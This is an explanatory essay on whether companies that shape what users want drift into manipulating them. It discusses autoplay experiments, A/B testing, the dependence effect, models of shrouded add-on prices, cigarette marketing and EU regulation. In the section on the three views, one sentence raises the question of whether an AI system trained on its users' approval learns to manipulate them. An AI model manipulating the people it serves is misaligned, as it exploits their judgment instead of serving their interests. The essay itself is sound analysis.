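# Do technology companies that shape what users want drift into manipulating them?

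## What it means for a company to shape what its users want

Preference shaping is any lasting change in what people want that a company's product or marketing causes, whether the change is good or bad for them. A music service that introduces a listener to jazz has shaped a preference, and so has a game that leaves a player wanting to gamble. Manipulation is a narrower idea. A working definition is influence that works by getting around a person's judgment or exploiting its weak points rather than by giving reasons, though rival definitions classify some real cases differently.

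Shops, newspapers and broadcasters shaped what people want long before software did, but a software company can record how each user responds and change the product the same week. It can do this at great scale. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) puts YouTube's audience at over two billion people a month.

The designers of a hypothetical video app add autoplay, so the next episode starts unless the viewer stops it. They mean it as a convenience. In tests, people watch more with it on. In a later redesign, the team moves the off switch deeper into the menus. After a year or two, users expect and want the unbroken feed. People disagree about whether the convenience ever became manipulation.

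### Five things a product can change

A false low-stock warning makes a shopper believe that only two pairs of shoes are left, but the shopper doesn't like the shoes any more than before. A pre-ticked add-on changes a single choice, so the buyer leaves with insurance they never asked for, but the next day they don't want insurance any more than they did before. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would ban both tricks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Digital Fairness Act*.

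Habits are different because they last. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk*, a campaign document on the same law, gives the example of streaks, which count the consecutive days a person has used an app and pressure them to return. A person can keep up a streak for a year without liking the app much.

As an example of a changed taste, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity up to abstract values such as security or achievement, and they argue that using technology can change every layer. Changes in values are the hardest to attribute to a product. Public like counts on a photo-sharing app could plausibly lead someone, over years, to care more about approval and less about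 privacy, but changes in that person's friends, age and job over the same years could also explain the shift.

Only the last two, tastes and values, are plainly preferences. A habit becomes a preference when the person would miss the thing if it went away. The distinction matters for the evidence because we can't learn whether a seller can change what buyers want by studying a trick that sells them insurance they don't want.

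### Routes of influence

Companies reach users in several ways, and most products combine them.

- Defaults and layout. A default is what happens when the user does nothing. On Netflix the next episode starts after five seconds of inactivity, according to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). Layout settles which options are one tap away and which are six.

- Recommendations. A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting the user's response. Lukoff and colleagues cite a figure of more than 70% for the share of YouTube viewing time that recommendations drive.

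- Notifications and rewards. Alerts call people back, and streaks or unpredictable prizes give them a reason to come. Some games take away a player's resources if the player fails to return on schedule. Alerts can also work the other way: some users say they check their phones less because they know an alert will come.

- Advertising. In online behavioural advertising, which Zard (2024) describes in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, companies infer people's interests from what they do and let advertisers aim at them. An older case from shops shows the logic. The US retailer Target worked out from purchases which customers were probably pregnant, and posted them booklets about diapers.

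- Conversation with an AI system. An assistant can answer objections and fit its case to the person. By February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report, who add that in experiments AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

### Engagement and A/B tests

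Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, clicks, messages sent, or days on which users return. Companies like it because the data is cheap to collect and arrives quickly. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a company intends to measure, such as benefit to the user.

A company runs an A/B test to find out whether a change raises engagement. It randomly assigns each user one of two versions, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the change.

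The effects are often tiny. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which about two months of improvements to the recommender raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. For someone who watches on 200 days a year, that is less than half a day. But the gains add up, so a company that keeps the winner of each test can change users' behavior a lot in steps that no user would notice. The paper compares its result with an estimate that going back to the main type of algorithm used ten years ago would cut days with a play by 4%.

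A company can't learn from an A/B test on viewing time whether people are glad they watched more. People don't always want to watch less, either. Lukoff and colleagues point out that screen time is often a poor guide to people's wishes, which tend to be specific. For example, people may want to spend less time on the Facebook newsfeed but not in Facebook groups.

### The autoplay example, step by step

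At launch, autoplay saves the viewer from hunting for the remote. Whether or not this bypasses their judgment, it changes the effect of doing nothing, which used to end the evening and now extends it. In a survey of 120 US YouTube users, Lukoff and colleagues found that autoplay and recommendations were the main things that made people feel less in control. Yet in design sessions with 13 users, they found that people who only wanted to relax preferred to let the app lead, while people who had come for something definite, such as a recipe, wanted the controls themselves. The same feature can therefore suit a viewer at one time and work against them at another. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposed Act treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Letting the next video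 play could therefore count as a choice that a trader can unfairly distort.

The website Startuppedia quotes an online commenter, whose identity is unconfirmed, who claims to have built Netflix's autoplay and remembers it raising hours watched more than any other feature the company tested. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* provides better evidence. Researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States in 2023 and had a random half turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. After adjusting for each group's earlier viewing, those without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than those who kept it on, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. That is a large effect for people who had averaged about 50 minutes a day. However, the sample was small, the period was short, and viewing logs cannot distinguish someone watching from someone asleep.

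Once the video app's company has such a result, it knows that viewers stay longer when it removes the pause in which they might have stopped. Whether the company crosses a line by keeping the feature depends on what counts as manipulation. Its new knowledge matters if manipulation requires intent, but not if manipulation depends only on the effect on viewers, since the feature works as it did before. Viewers' own reports don't settle the question. Before the autoplay experiment began, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% said they did not like shows to continue automatically, even though all of them had the feature on.

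Next the designers move the autoplay switch. Netflix shows how much a switch's position could matter. Its users could change the setting only in a web browser, the researchers noted, while 92% of the participants usually watched on a smart TV. (The researchers date the switch to 2020, but *Stranger Things 3* (Stark, 2018) had already located it in the browser's account menu. The 2020 addition that Tubefilter (2020) described was a switch for previews while browsing.) So Netflix's switch was awkward to reach from early on, whereas the invented app's designers made theirs harder to reach. Their move fits the working definition of manipulation better than anything before it, because it gives viewers no reason to keep autoplay and relies on them not looking for the switch. Still, menus have limited room, and a team might move a rarely used setting to tidy them. Would the same move be manipulation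 only if the team made it to protect the viewing figures?

Last, users come to want the feed. When the autoplay experiment ended, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. Some of those who planned to turn it back on cited comfort. One wrote, "I like putting things back like they were", which sounds more like attachment to a default than a taste for autoplay. All of them had lived with the feature before the study, so we can't tell from their answers whether autoplay met a want they already had or created it. They also answered without knowing how much it had affected their viewing. An endorsement test involves asking people whether they still stand by a choice or a taste once they know how it was influenced, and nobody had asked these users. If most of them would say yes, it is hard to see who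 has been wronged, though perhaps a want that autoplay produced is a poor basis for judging autoplay.

### The drift claim

The drift claim is that as a company gains influence over what its users want, a larger share of that influence becomes manipulative. A company that doubles its audience and treats each user as before may do twice the harm without drifting. The claim describes a tendency across many companies, so one company's behavior can't prove or refute it.

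*Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief by Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), argues that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models". On this account the business model is the cause, so a small company that depends on engagement would also have an incentive to use such designs. Growth is relevant because the brief also argues that companies' advantages in power and information make these designs easier to carry out.

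The claim has three parts, and each could turn out false.

1. Companies have the capacity to change what people want, and not just what they click. Suppose researchers took autoplay away from a random group of long-standing users and found, some months later, that they neither missed it nor chose it when offered. If the same held for feeds, streaks and the rest, companies would be steering behaviour while leaving wants where they were.

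2. Companies gain more from manipulating users than from serving them. Tests that ran for a year or more would count against this if the versions users endorsed, once they knew how they worked, earned at least as much as the manipulative ones. That could happen if people who feel tricked eventually cancel. A two-week test would miss it.

3. Nothing reliable stops them. The evidence against would be a record of companies giving up profitable manipulative features, and staying away from them, because customers left, rivals offered something cleaner or a regulator stepped in.

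Even if all three parts hold, they explain only why manipulation happens and don't establish a drift toward it. For manipulation's share to rise with the company's influence, at least one of the parts has to strengthen as the company grows. Better data might increase the capacity, for instance, or a shortage of alternatives might weaken the restraint.

Europe is now testing the third part. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll could push people into "autopilot mode", in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's Instagram and Facebook and wanted autoplay off by default, a position whose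 legal basis Verfassungsblog (2026) called contestable. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further by banning interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" for every online trader, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc reports that it would also let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. The proposed act and a companion proposal on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the act, so it is still uncertain whether it will restrain companies.

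### Three views

People who have thought about the drift claim mostly hold one of three views, and each explains the video app's buried switch differently. The first is that competition pushes companies to manipulate. If a rival hides its switch and gains viewing hours, the app's designers must do the same or fall behind, even if they would prefer not to. The second is that creating wants is a normal part of commerce, and customers can protect themselves by finding the setting or cancelling the subscription. The third is that software tuned to engagement arrives at manipulative designs by trial and error, without anyone intending them.

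People disagree about where shaping a taste ends and manipulation begins, and about how far companies can change what users want at all. They also disagree about whether competition, paying customers and the law keep companies from manipulating users, and whether companies behave worse as their influence grows. AI assistants raise the further questions of whether a system trained on its users' approval learns to manipulate them, and whether advertising turns its advice into manipulation.

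## The view that competition pushes companies to manipulate

People who hold the first of the three views think competition often harms customers, although most people expect it to protect them, since a shop that cheats its customers should lose them to one that doesn't. If customers make mistakes they don't notice, a company that earns money from those mistakes can afford lower prices or better shows than a company that refuses to.

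### Galbraith's dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought the usual defence of markets, that companies leave people better off by producing more of what they want, fails if making the goods also creates the wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him these goods would be a kindness. But if he had raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to buy more goods.

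Galbraith argued that production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours own, and companies pay for advertising, whose "central function is to create desires". He called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the output that satisfies them. A later edition of the book put total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith granted that not all of it was spent on creating wants.

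His conclusion is fairly modest. He doesn't say that the new goods are worthless, only that we can't assume people are better off with more of them. Applied to the video app, if the company taught its viewers to want an unbroken feed, then their enjoyment of the feed is weak evidence that it does them good. (Friedrich Hayek's reply, according to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on Galbraith, was that people learn almost all their wants from others, including their love of music and literature.)

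The argument has two gaps. Heavy spending on advertising doesn't prove that advertising creates wants, because companies might spend just as much to take customers from each other. And a company can create a want honestly, by showing people something good they hadn't known about. To show that creating wants leads to manipulation, we need some reason why companies would prefer to exploit customers' weaknesses.

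### Why companies that leave errors alone lose

Forty years later, the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999) offered such a reason in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*. The paper is about who should pay when dangerous products injure people, but its argument applies to almost anything on sale.

This view starts from the finding that people's errors are predictable. We tend to think that other people are more likely to come to harm than we are. We judge a product's danger by the experiences that come easily to mind, which are mostly uneventful. We also respond to wording. *Product-Related Risk and Cognitive Biases* (Henderson and Rachlinski, 2000) describes an experiment in which people preferred hamburger labelled 75% fat free to hamburger labelled 25% fat. Random errors would roughly cancel out across many buyers, but predictable ones don't, and a seller can plan around them.

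Legal scholars had been arguing about whether buyers underestimate or overestimate risks. Hanson and Kysar thought the research couldn't settle the question and that the answer didn't matter much, because the seller can choose which errors to bring out. They compared the seller to a psychologist designing a survey. Knowing that the psychologist wrote the questions and hopes for an interesting result helps predict whether people taking the survey will fall for a trick of wording. Sellers likewise control the wording and the setting, and they have more money at stake than the psychologist does.

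The next step in the argument is that companies can profit from buyers' errors. Someone who thinks a ladder is safer than it is will pay more for it, and the seller keeps the extra money even if the buyer falls and gets hurt.

Finally, competition selects for the companies that do this. A company that doesn't exploit its customers' errors earns less from each of them and loses out to competitors, until "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive". No manager has to intend this or know any psychology. Suppose that five ladder companies choose their packaging by taste, and one box happens to make the ladder look especially safe. That ladder sells best, so the other companies copy the box, and all five end up exploiting the same error.

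Hanson and Kysar adapted an argument that Milton Friedman had used to defend economists' assumption of rational behaviour. Friedman pointed out that expert billiards players play as if they knew the physics of the table. In the same way, he argued, companies that survive act as if they had worked out how to maximise profit, whatever their managers are thinking. Hanson and Kysar replied that the survivors will then also act as if they had studied their customers' weaknesses. An economist who relies on Friedman's argument to show that markets work well can't easily reject theirs.

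They defined manipulation broadly, as using predictable errors to influence what people perceive and therefore do. In one of their examples, Campbell's knew it could raise soup sales by 6% by having its cans shelved out of alphabetical order, because shoppers looking for tomato would come across the clam chowder. Because their definition doesn't require harm, this is manipulation even when the shopper is happy with the chowder. So even if competition does spread manipulation in this sense, some of that manipulation will be harmless.

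### The cigarette evidence

In a companion article, also from 1999, Hanson and Kysar looked for evidence in gas stations, supermarkets and advertising. They then examined the cigarette industry at length, which they thought had depended on manipulation more than any other industry. They argued that decades of marketing had raised demand for cigarettes and lowered smokers' sense of the risk.

The best-known episode began in January 1964, when the US Surgeon General published the first official report on smoking and health. According to the National Cancer Institute (2001), smokers were frightened but nicotine made it hard to quit, so many were ready to switch to a cigarette with less tar once advertising had convinced them that this was a real step towards health. In a later survey publicised by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 61% of Marlboro Lights smokers thought the cigarettes were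 less dangerous because they had filters. The group says the companies knew these cigarettes carried the same risk as others.

In a 1973 memo, Claude Teague of the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds advised against selling a new brand for the young as a healthy one, and wrote that "the warning label on the package may be a plus". Hanson and Kysar cited the memo alongside studies in which warnings on violent television programmes made them more appealing to the young. The industry could reassure older smokers about danger while using danger to attract younger ones. This fits the claim that sellers exploit whichever consumer error suits them, and it suggests that companies can use a regulator's remedy in their marketing.

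Henderson and Rachlinski, who opposed the stricter liability rules that Hanson and Kysar wanted, thought it almost obvious that manufacturers try to exploit human weakness. But they said that Hanson and Kysar's examples were anecdotes that showed companies trying to manipulate customers and rarely showed them succeeding. People are slow to buy anything new, their budgets are limited, and they have learned to ignore advertisements. This criticism seems right about most of the examples. The Teague memo records a hope, and although the survey shows that smokers held false beliefs, it doesn't show how many would have held them without the advertising.

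Henderson and Rachlinski also pointed out that sellers exaggerate some risks and hide others. A company selling expensive tyres, for example, wants drivers to worry about accidents. This fairly corrects Hanson and Kysar's focus on hidden dangers, but it does little to weaken the competition view, which requires only that companies encourage whichever errors sell their own products.

The more serious problem is that cigarettes are a poor test of what competition does. A staff report by the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, examined industry features that encouraged manufacturers to coordinate and evidence that they had market power. When manufacturers did compete hard, they did so partly by scaring smokers about rival brands. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, recounts that individual companies tried this in the late 1950s and that it worked for some of them. Competition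 did then bring the danger of smoking into the open, though the companies used that danger to sell filtered cigarettes as the healthier choice.

### From the supermarket shelf to the phone

A supermarket can arrange its shelves around the weaknesses of the average shopper, but every shopper sees the same shelves. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2014) argued that software removes this limit. He wrote that companies now study their customers in great detail, increasingly personalise everything each customer sees, and can reach people at any hour instead of waiting for them to come to the shop. Together, these changes let a company look for one person's weakness and even trigger it.

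He imagined someone trying not to snack who gets a text message from the nearest doughnut shop when least able to resist. A real marketing study, which caused some outrage, claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to focus on such "prime vulnerability moments" when selling beauty products. The study shows what some marketers would like to do, but not whether such timing works.

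Calo summed up market manipulation as "nudging for profit". Behavioural economists use "nudge" to mean a change in how a choice is presented that steers people towards what is good for them and leaves them free to refuse. A company can use the same techniques to steer people towards what is good for the company. Like Hanson and Kysar, Calo thought that competitors could push out companies that decline to do this.

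Software also speeds up the selection that Hanson and Kysar described. In the ladder example, the industry learns which box works by watching some companies grow and others shrink, which may take years. A company that runs A/B tests can try both boxes in two weeks. Its rivals can do the same, so each company can hold back for less time before it falls behind.

### Someone else would have done it

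The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller make the most general version of the argument in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). According to a Cato Institute review of the book, they extend the word "phishing" from email fraud to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interest but not their own. This is narrower than Hanson and Kysar's idea of manipulation because the customer has to end up worse off, which excludes the shopper who enjoys the clam chowder.

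Akerlof and Shiller's mechanism also differs a bit from Hanson and Kysar's, in which honest companies fail. They argue that manipulation can spread without any honest company failing, because any weakness that nobody has exploited yet is an opening for a new business. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells large cinnamon rolls. In a passage that Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* quotes, they write that if Cinnabon's founders hadn't thought of it, "sooner or later someone else would have had a similar" idea. Washington Monthly accordingly read the book as a warning about market pressure rather than a story about unscrupulous people.

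Cinnabon may not be a good example, since plenty of people who buy a cinnamon roll would stand by the choice. The Econlib review's comparison with junk email is more helpful. Junk email annoyed nearly everyone who got it, and presumably kept coming because a few people bought something. When it costs almost nothing to reach people, a small number of victims can keep a trick profitable.

But if companies take every chance to profit, we would expect one of them to tell its rivals' customers how they are losing money and offer them something better. The economist Carl Shapiro made roughly this argument in 1995 about equipment makers who charge too much for parts and supplies.

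### Why an honest seller need not win

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed that a company may win no customers by exposing a rival's hidden costs. Their model concerns products with an add-on, such as ink for a printer. Some buyers are naive, meaning that they don't foresee a hidden cost or their own later behaviour. In the printer example, they compare the prices of printers without thinking about ink.

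In an invented example, a printer costs 100 to make and its ink costs 20. Sellers charge 60 for the ink but don't mention that price, so they make 40 on the ink each naive buyer needs. They compete for these buyers by cutting the printer's price, which can fall to 60, where the loss on the printer equals the profit on the ink. An honest seller with the same costs has to charge 120 in all, say 100 for the printer and 20 for the ink. Naive buyers see a printer for 60 beside one for 100 and choose the cheaper one.

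Now the honest seller pays for an advertisement that explains the trick, and every buyer understands it. As a third option, an informed buyer can buy the cheap printer and get ink elsewhere for 30, counting the trouble of finding it.

| What the buyer does | Printer | Ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys both from a hidden-price seller | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Buys both from the honest seller | 100 | 20 | 120 |
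| Buys the hidden-price printer and gets ink elsewhere | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The informed buyer takes the third option. The advertisement has saved that buyer 30 and cost the hidden-price seller its profit on the ink, but it hasn't brought the honest seller any sales. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. A buyer who has learned the trick is worth less to every seller, so no seller wants to teach it. In their example, a hotel spends $100 to provide a room, advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference on parking, phone calls and room service. A guest who knows this pays $80 and puts up with $10 of inconvenience to avoid the extras, which is still better than paying an honest hotel $100.

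If every buyer learned the trick, sellers couldn't keep selling printers for 60. When a share *s* of buyers is naive, a hidden-price seller breaks even by charging 100 − 40*s* for the printer. If half of buyers are naive, the printer costs 80. Naive buyers then pay 140 in total and informed buyers pay 110, so informed buyers still prefer the hidden-price seller to the honest one, who charges 120. In effect, naive buyers pay part of the informed buyers' bill. This lasts as long as more than a quarter of buyers are naive. Below that share, buying from the hidden-price seller would cost an informed buyer more than 120 in total, and in the model sellers start to state the ink price openly. They charge 90 for the printer and 30 for ink, which is the most an informed buyer will pay before going elsewhere.

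When every buyer is naive, the trick leaves each paying 120, the same as at the honest seller, because competition makes sellers use their profit on ink to lower the price of the printer. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi 2018), a survey of this research, confirms that competition protects naive buyers from their own mistakes in the simplest models. In more realistic models, it often moves money from naive buyers to informed ones and draws in people who shouldn't be buying. For example, someone who values printing at 90 would refuse the honest printer at 100, but would buy the other one for 60 and end up paying 120.

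Gabaix and Laibson's evidence about printers and banks is about twenty years old, but it fits the model. Over a printer's life, the ink cost ten times as much as the printer, and only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. In a British survey, about half of bank customers said they had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. If all buyers were fully rational, sellers would gain nothing by hiding a price, because buyers would assume that a hidden price was a high one. Sellers take the trouble to hide prices, which is some evidence that many buyers are naive.

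A similar trap could arise for the video app, although it has no ink to sell and economists have separate models for companies that compete for attention. Suppose hiding the autoplay switch brings in extra viewing hours, and the company spends the extra advertising money on better shows. A rival that keeps its switch in plain view has less to spend. If the rival runs a campaign telling the first company's viewers that they are watching more than they mean to, those who listen can find the switch, turn autoplay off and stay for the better shows.

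### What the argument assumes

All of this depends on people continuing to make the error. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have held their accounts, so people do learn. Gabaix and Laibson expect each trick to fade as customers learn it, but they give three reasons why trickery in general might last: new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new tricks. The third matters most for software, since a company that redesigns its product every few weeks can change the trick faster than customers learn it.

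The models also assume that naive buyers never grow suspicious of a deal that looks too good. Heidhues and Kőszegi find this plausible as a starting point but admit there is little evidence for it. They say theory in their field is far ahead of the data.

The error also has to be profitable after counting what the company loses when customers find out. In a counterexample from Hanson and Kysar's own article, popular restaurants and sports leagues could charge much more on nights when they are full, but they mostly don't, because regular customers would resent it and stop coming. Gabaix and Laibson mention rival researchers who think some companies with expensive add-ons are making a mistake and would earn more from a reputation for fair prices. If those researchers are right, competition should eventually reward the fair companies.

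The printer result also requires that informed buyers have a cheap substitute for the seller's ink. If ink from elsewhere cost 60 instead of 30, an informed buyer would pay 120 with either seller and would have no reason to stay with the one that hides its prices. When Gabaix and Laibson let buyers decide how much of the add-on to use, they found that sellers keep hiding prices only if informed buyers have fairly cheap substitutes. A printer maker that blocks other companies' cartridges may therefore make it easier for an honest rival to win customers.

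The printer trick, like the pre-ticked insurance, doesn't change what people want. The competition view's claim that companies can do so still depends on Galbraith and on products such as cigarettes that create a craving by themselves.

### Competition or dominance?

None of the arguments after Galbraith's requires market power. The sellers in the printer example make no profit overall, and any seller that gave up the trick while the others kept it would lose its naive customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that companies may have a strong incentive to confuse buyers about hidden fees, especially when competition is fierce.

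Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion for different reasons. In her account, Google, followed by Facebook and others, recorded more of people's behaviour than they needed to run their services. They used the records to predict what people would do, and sold the predictions to advertisers. A prediction is most reliable when the company helps to bring it about, so the companies went from watching people to steering them. Competition to offer the best predictions plays a part, but the companies' power over users comes from knowing far more about people than people know about them, and from being very hard to avoid.

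The two accounts imply different remedies. An effective ban on collecting behavioural records would stop the kind of manipulation Zuboff describes, but it wouldn't affect the price of ink, because the printer maker doesn't need to know anything about its customers. Calo's account falls between the two, since the companies he describes face competition and also keep records on everyone.

Galbraith came to base his argument on the size of companies. In a 1967 book, he argued that General Motors was so large that its designs were the fashion. Econlib's entry points out that the company had about half of the US market when he wrote, but that its share had fallen by more than half by 2005. This decline is a problem for Galbraith's argument but not for the competition view, which doesn't assume that a giant company controls public taste.

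However, the competition view doesn't easily explain why companies would drift into manipulation as they gain influence. Companies with more influence often have fewer serious rivals, and so less pressure to hide the autoplay switch. The view implies drift only if something else grows with the company, such as the store of data on users that Calo describes. Otherwise, we should expect the video app to hide its switch while it is competing for subscribers. If companies mostly began manipulating users only after their rivals had gone, that would count against the competition view and in favour of something closer to Zuboff's.

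## The view that creating wants is normal and customers can protect themselves

Many wants are learned, such as the desire to read Jane Austen. People who hold this view conclude that a company that teaches its customers to want something has done nothing unusual. They add that customers can stop using the product if it disappoints them, go to a rival or change the settings.

### Hayek's reply to Galbraith

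Galbraith wrote that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him", in a passage Econlib quotes. Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted that production creates most wants. He thought our innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. But he denied that a want matters less for being learned. Nobody wanted novels before anyone wrote them, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would be worthless. Hayek also saw nothing wrong with schools deliberately giving children a taste for literature, and even employing writers to do it.

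Hayek also thought Galbraith had exaggerated producers' power. Every producer tries to make people want its goods, but customers also see what rivals offer and what their neighbours buy. Producers influence tastes, but "no producer can in any real sense 'determine' them". Even a customer under pressure from only one producer, he thought, would soon feel the much stronger influence of other people's example.

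Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. Part of the dispute is therefore factual, and the facts may have changed since 1961. On a social network, other people's example reaches a user partly through a feed that the company arranges. If the video app tells a viewer which series her friends have just finished, their influence no longer works against the company's, although she also talks to them elsewhere.

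### Showing people what they want

Apple co-founder Steve Jobs told *Business Week* in 1998 that often "people don't know what they want until you show it to them". The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* discusses this alongside Galbraith's argument, which implies that Apple contrived the demand for the iPad because nobody would want one if Apple hadn't made it. The longer quotation in *Focus Groups & Naming*, a post by the naming agency Igor, shows that Jobs was explaining why it is hard to design products by focus group. He meant that customers can't invent the product for you, though they could still be good judges of it once it exists.

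Ten years later, in an interview with Morris (2008), *Steve Jobs Speaks Out*, he said that Apple's work was not about "convincing people that they want something they don't". He said the iPhone began with people at Apple and their friends hating the phones they had. If so, they already wanted a better phone, and Apple gave them a particular one to want. Customers could also turn Apple down. Jobs admitted that Apple TV had failed so far, because the first version put the contents of people's computers on their televisions when they mostly wanted movies. He said in the same interview that Apple did no market research, but *No, actually* (Slatkin, 2012) quotes a *Wired* report on court documents showing that the company surveyed iPhone buyers every quarter. The surveys asked about a product people already owned, so they fit the 1998 remark better than the 2008 one.

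A store demonstration differs from manipulation because it gives a shopper reasons to want the phone or not. She can try it, compare it with others and put it down. She would probably want it just as much after Apple explained how it had planned the demonstration. The video app's buried switch gives viewers no such reasons. In ten minutes with a phone, though, the shopper can learn how good the screen is but almost nothing about how carrying it for five years will affect her evenings.

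### Advertising that leaves tastes alone

Some economists doubt that advertising changes tastes at all. Bittlingmayer writes in the encyclopedia entry *Advertising* that most economists side with advertising's defenders most of the time.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. In their model, people ultimately want things such as musical enjoyment or prestige, which they produce for themselves from time, skill and purchases such as records or shoes. Someone who hears a lot of good music builds up listening skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, and gets more enjoyment from each hour. The listener then turns to music more because enjoyment takes less time and effort, while the underlying taste for it stays the same. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the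 euphoria that later doses bring, and a user may take more of it despite getting less from it.

They treat advertising as a change in what buyers believe a product will do for them. On their account, it works "not by changing tastes, but by changing prices". If a pair of shoes costs 100 and a buyer expects 10 units of prestige from them, each unit costs 10. If an advertisement persuades the buyer to expect 20 units, each costs 5, and the shoes look like a better way to get prestige than, say, a watch. The seller could raise the price to 200 before a unit cost 10 again.

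The model works the same way whether or not the advertisement is true. Stigler and Becker say that the knowledge advertising produces may be "real or fancied". A buyer who expects 20 units and gets 10 has a complaint against the seller even though her tastes did not change. The model also gives little reason to hope that rivals will keep advertisers honest, because a company may gain more from advertising when it faces more competition. When many other sources of prestige are on sale, one company's extra units hardly lower the price of prestige, so the company keeps more of the gain.

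The assumption of fixed tastes is hard to refute because you can redescribe almost any new want as a new skill or a new belief. Stigler and Becker grant that they can't prove it directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. By their account, a music service that introduces a listener to jazz makes her better at enjoying it without changing what she wants. Most people would say she now wants jazz. Neither description settles whether the service treated her well.

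In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) treated advertisements as something people consume alongside the product. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, they compared the two to popcorn and movies, each of which makes people want the other. In this theory, a person has fixed preferences over every combination of advertisements and products, so an advertisement can raise demand for shoes without changing those preferences. An advertisement is a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if someone has to pay them to see it.

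An unpleasant advertisement can still sell shoes, as an invented example shows. A pair costs 70 but is worth only 60 to one viewer, so he doesn't buy it. Then he sees an advertisement that makes him feel shabby, which is as unpleasant for him as losing 30. Owning the shoes would relieve some of that feeling, so they are now worth 75 to him and he buys them.

| | He doesn't buy | He buys |
|---|---|---|
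| Without the advertisement | 0 | −10 |
| With the advertisement | −30 | −25 |

Once the viewer has seen the advertisement, buying is the better choice, but he ends up 25 worse off than if he had never seen it. Becker and Murphy think many radio and television advertisements make people worse off in this way, by stirring up anxiety, envy or guilt. They argue that broadcasters have to compensate viewers with programmes they like. This viewer should agree to watch only if the programme is worth at least 25 to him.

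The economist John Quiggin (2006) concluded that the model mostly supports Galbraith. By its test, most television advertising is a bad, and billboards are worse because they take people's attention without offering a programme in return. Quiggin also pointed out that the model assumes people know their own tastes and how they may change. A viewer who wrongly believes that advertisements never affect him might sit through one for a programme worth only 5. Both models therefore make it harder to infer from rising sales that a company has corrupted anyone's wants, but they don't show that customers are better off.

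### How customers protect themselves

Defenders of this view can admit all that, as long as customers find out when a product is bad for them and can do something about it. Their simplest response is not to buy it again. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in February 2026, when a young woman known as Kaley took Meta to trial in Los Angeles over Instagram features she said had addicted her as a child. If people aren't having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?", according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

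Customers do reject products that companies promote heavily. Bowser's student paper *Does Advertising Create Preferences?* (2021) describes how Coca-Cola changed its recipe in April 1985, spent more on advertising and doubled its price promotions, then reversed the launch after 77 days. Bowser argues that Galbraith could be right only if advertised products never failed. That test is too strict, because advertising could create many wants and still fail to create one for the new Coke. In *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising*, Phillips defends advertising more carefully, granting that manipulative advertising would probably be wrong if it worked as critics say, but doubting that it does.

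Reputation also protects people who haven't bought yet. Hayek, in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *The meaning of competition* (2019), wrote that competition is largely a contest for good will, and that we learn through it which grocer, hotel or doctor will serve us well. Reviewers speed this up by letting buyers learn from other people's mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles court that profiting at users' expense is bad for the company in the long run.

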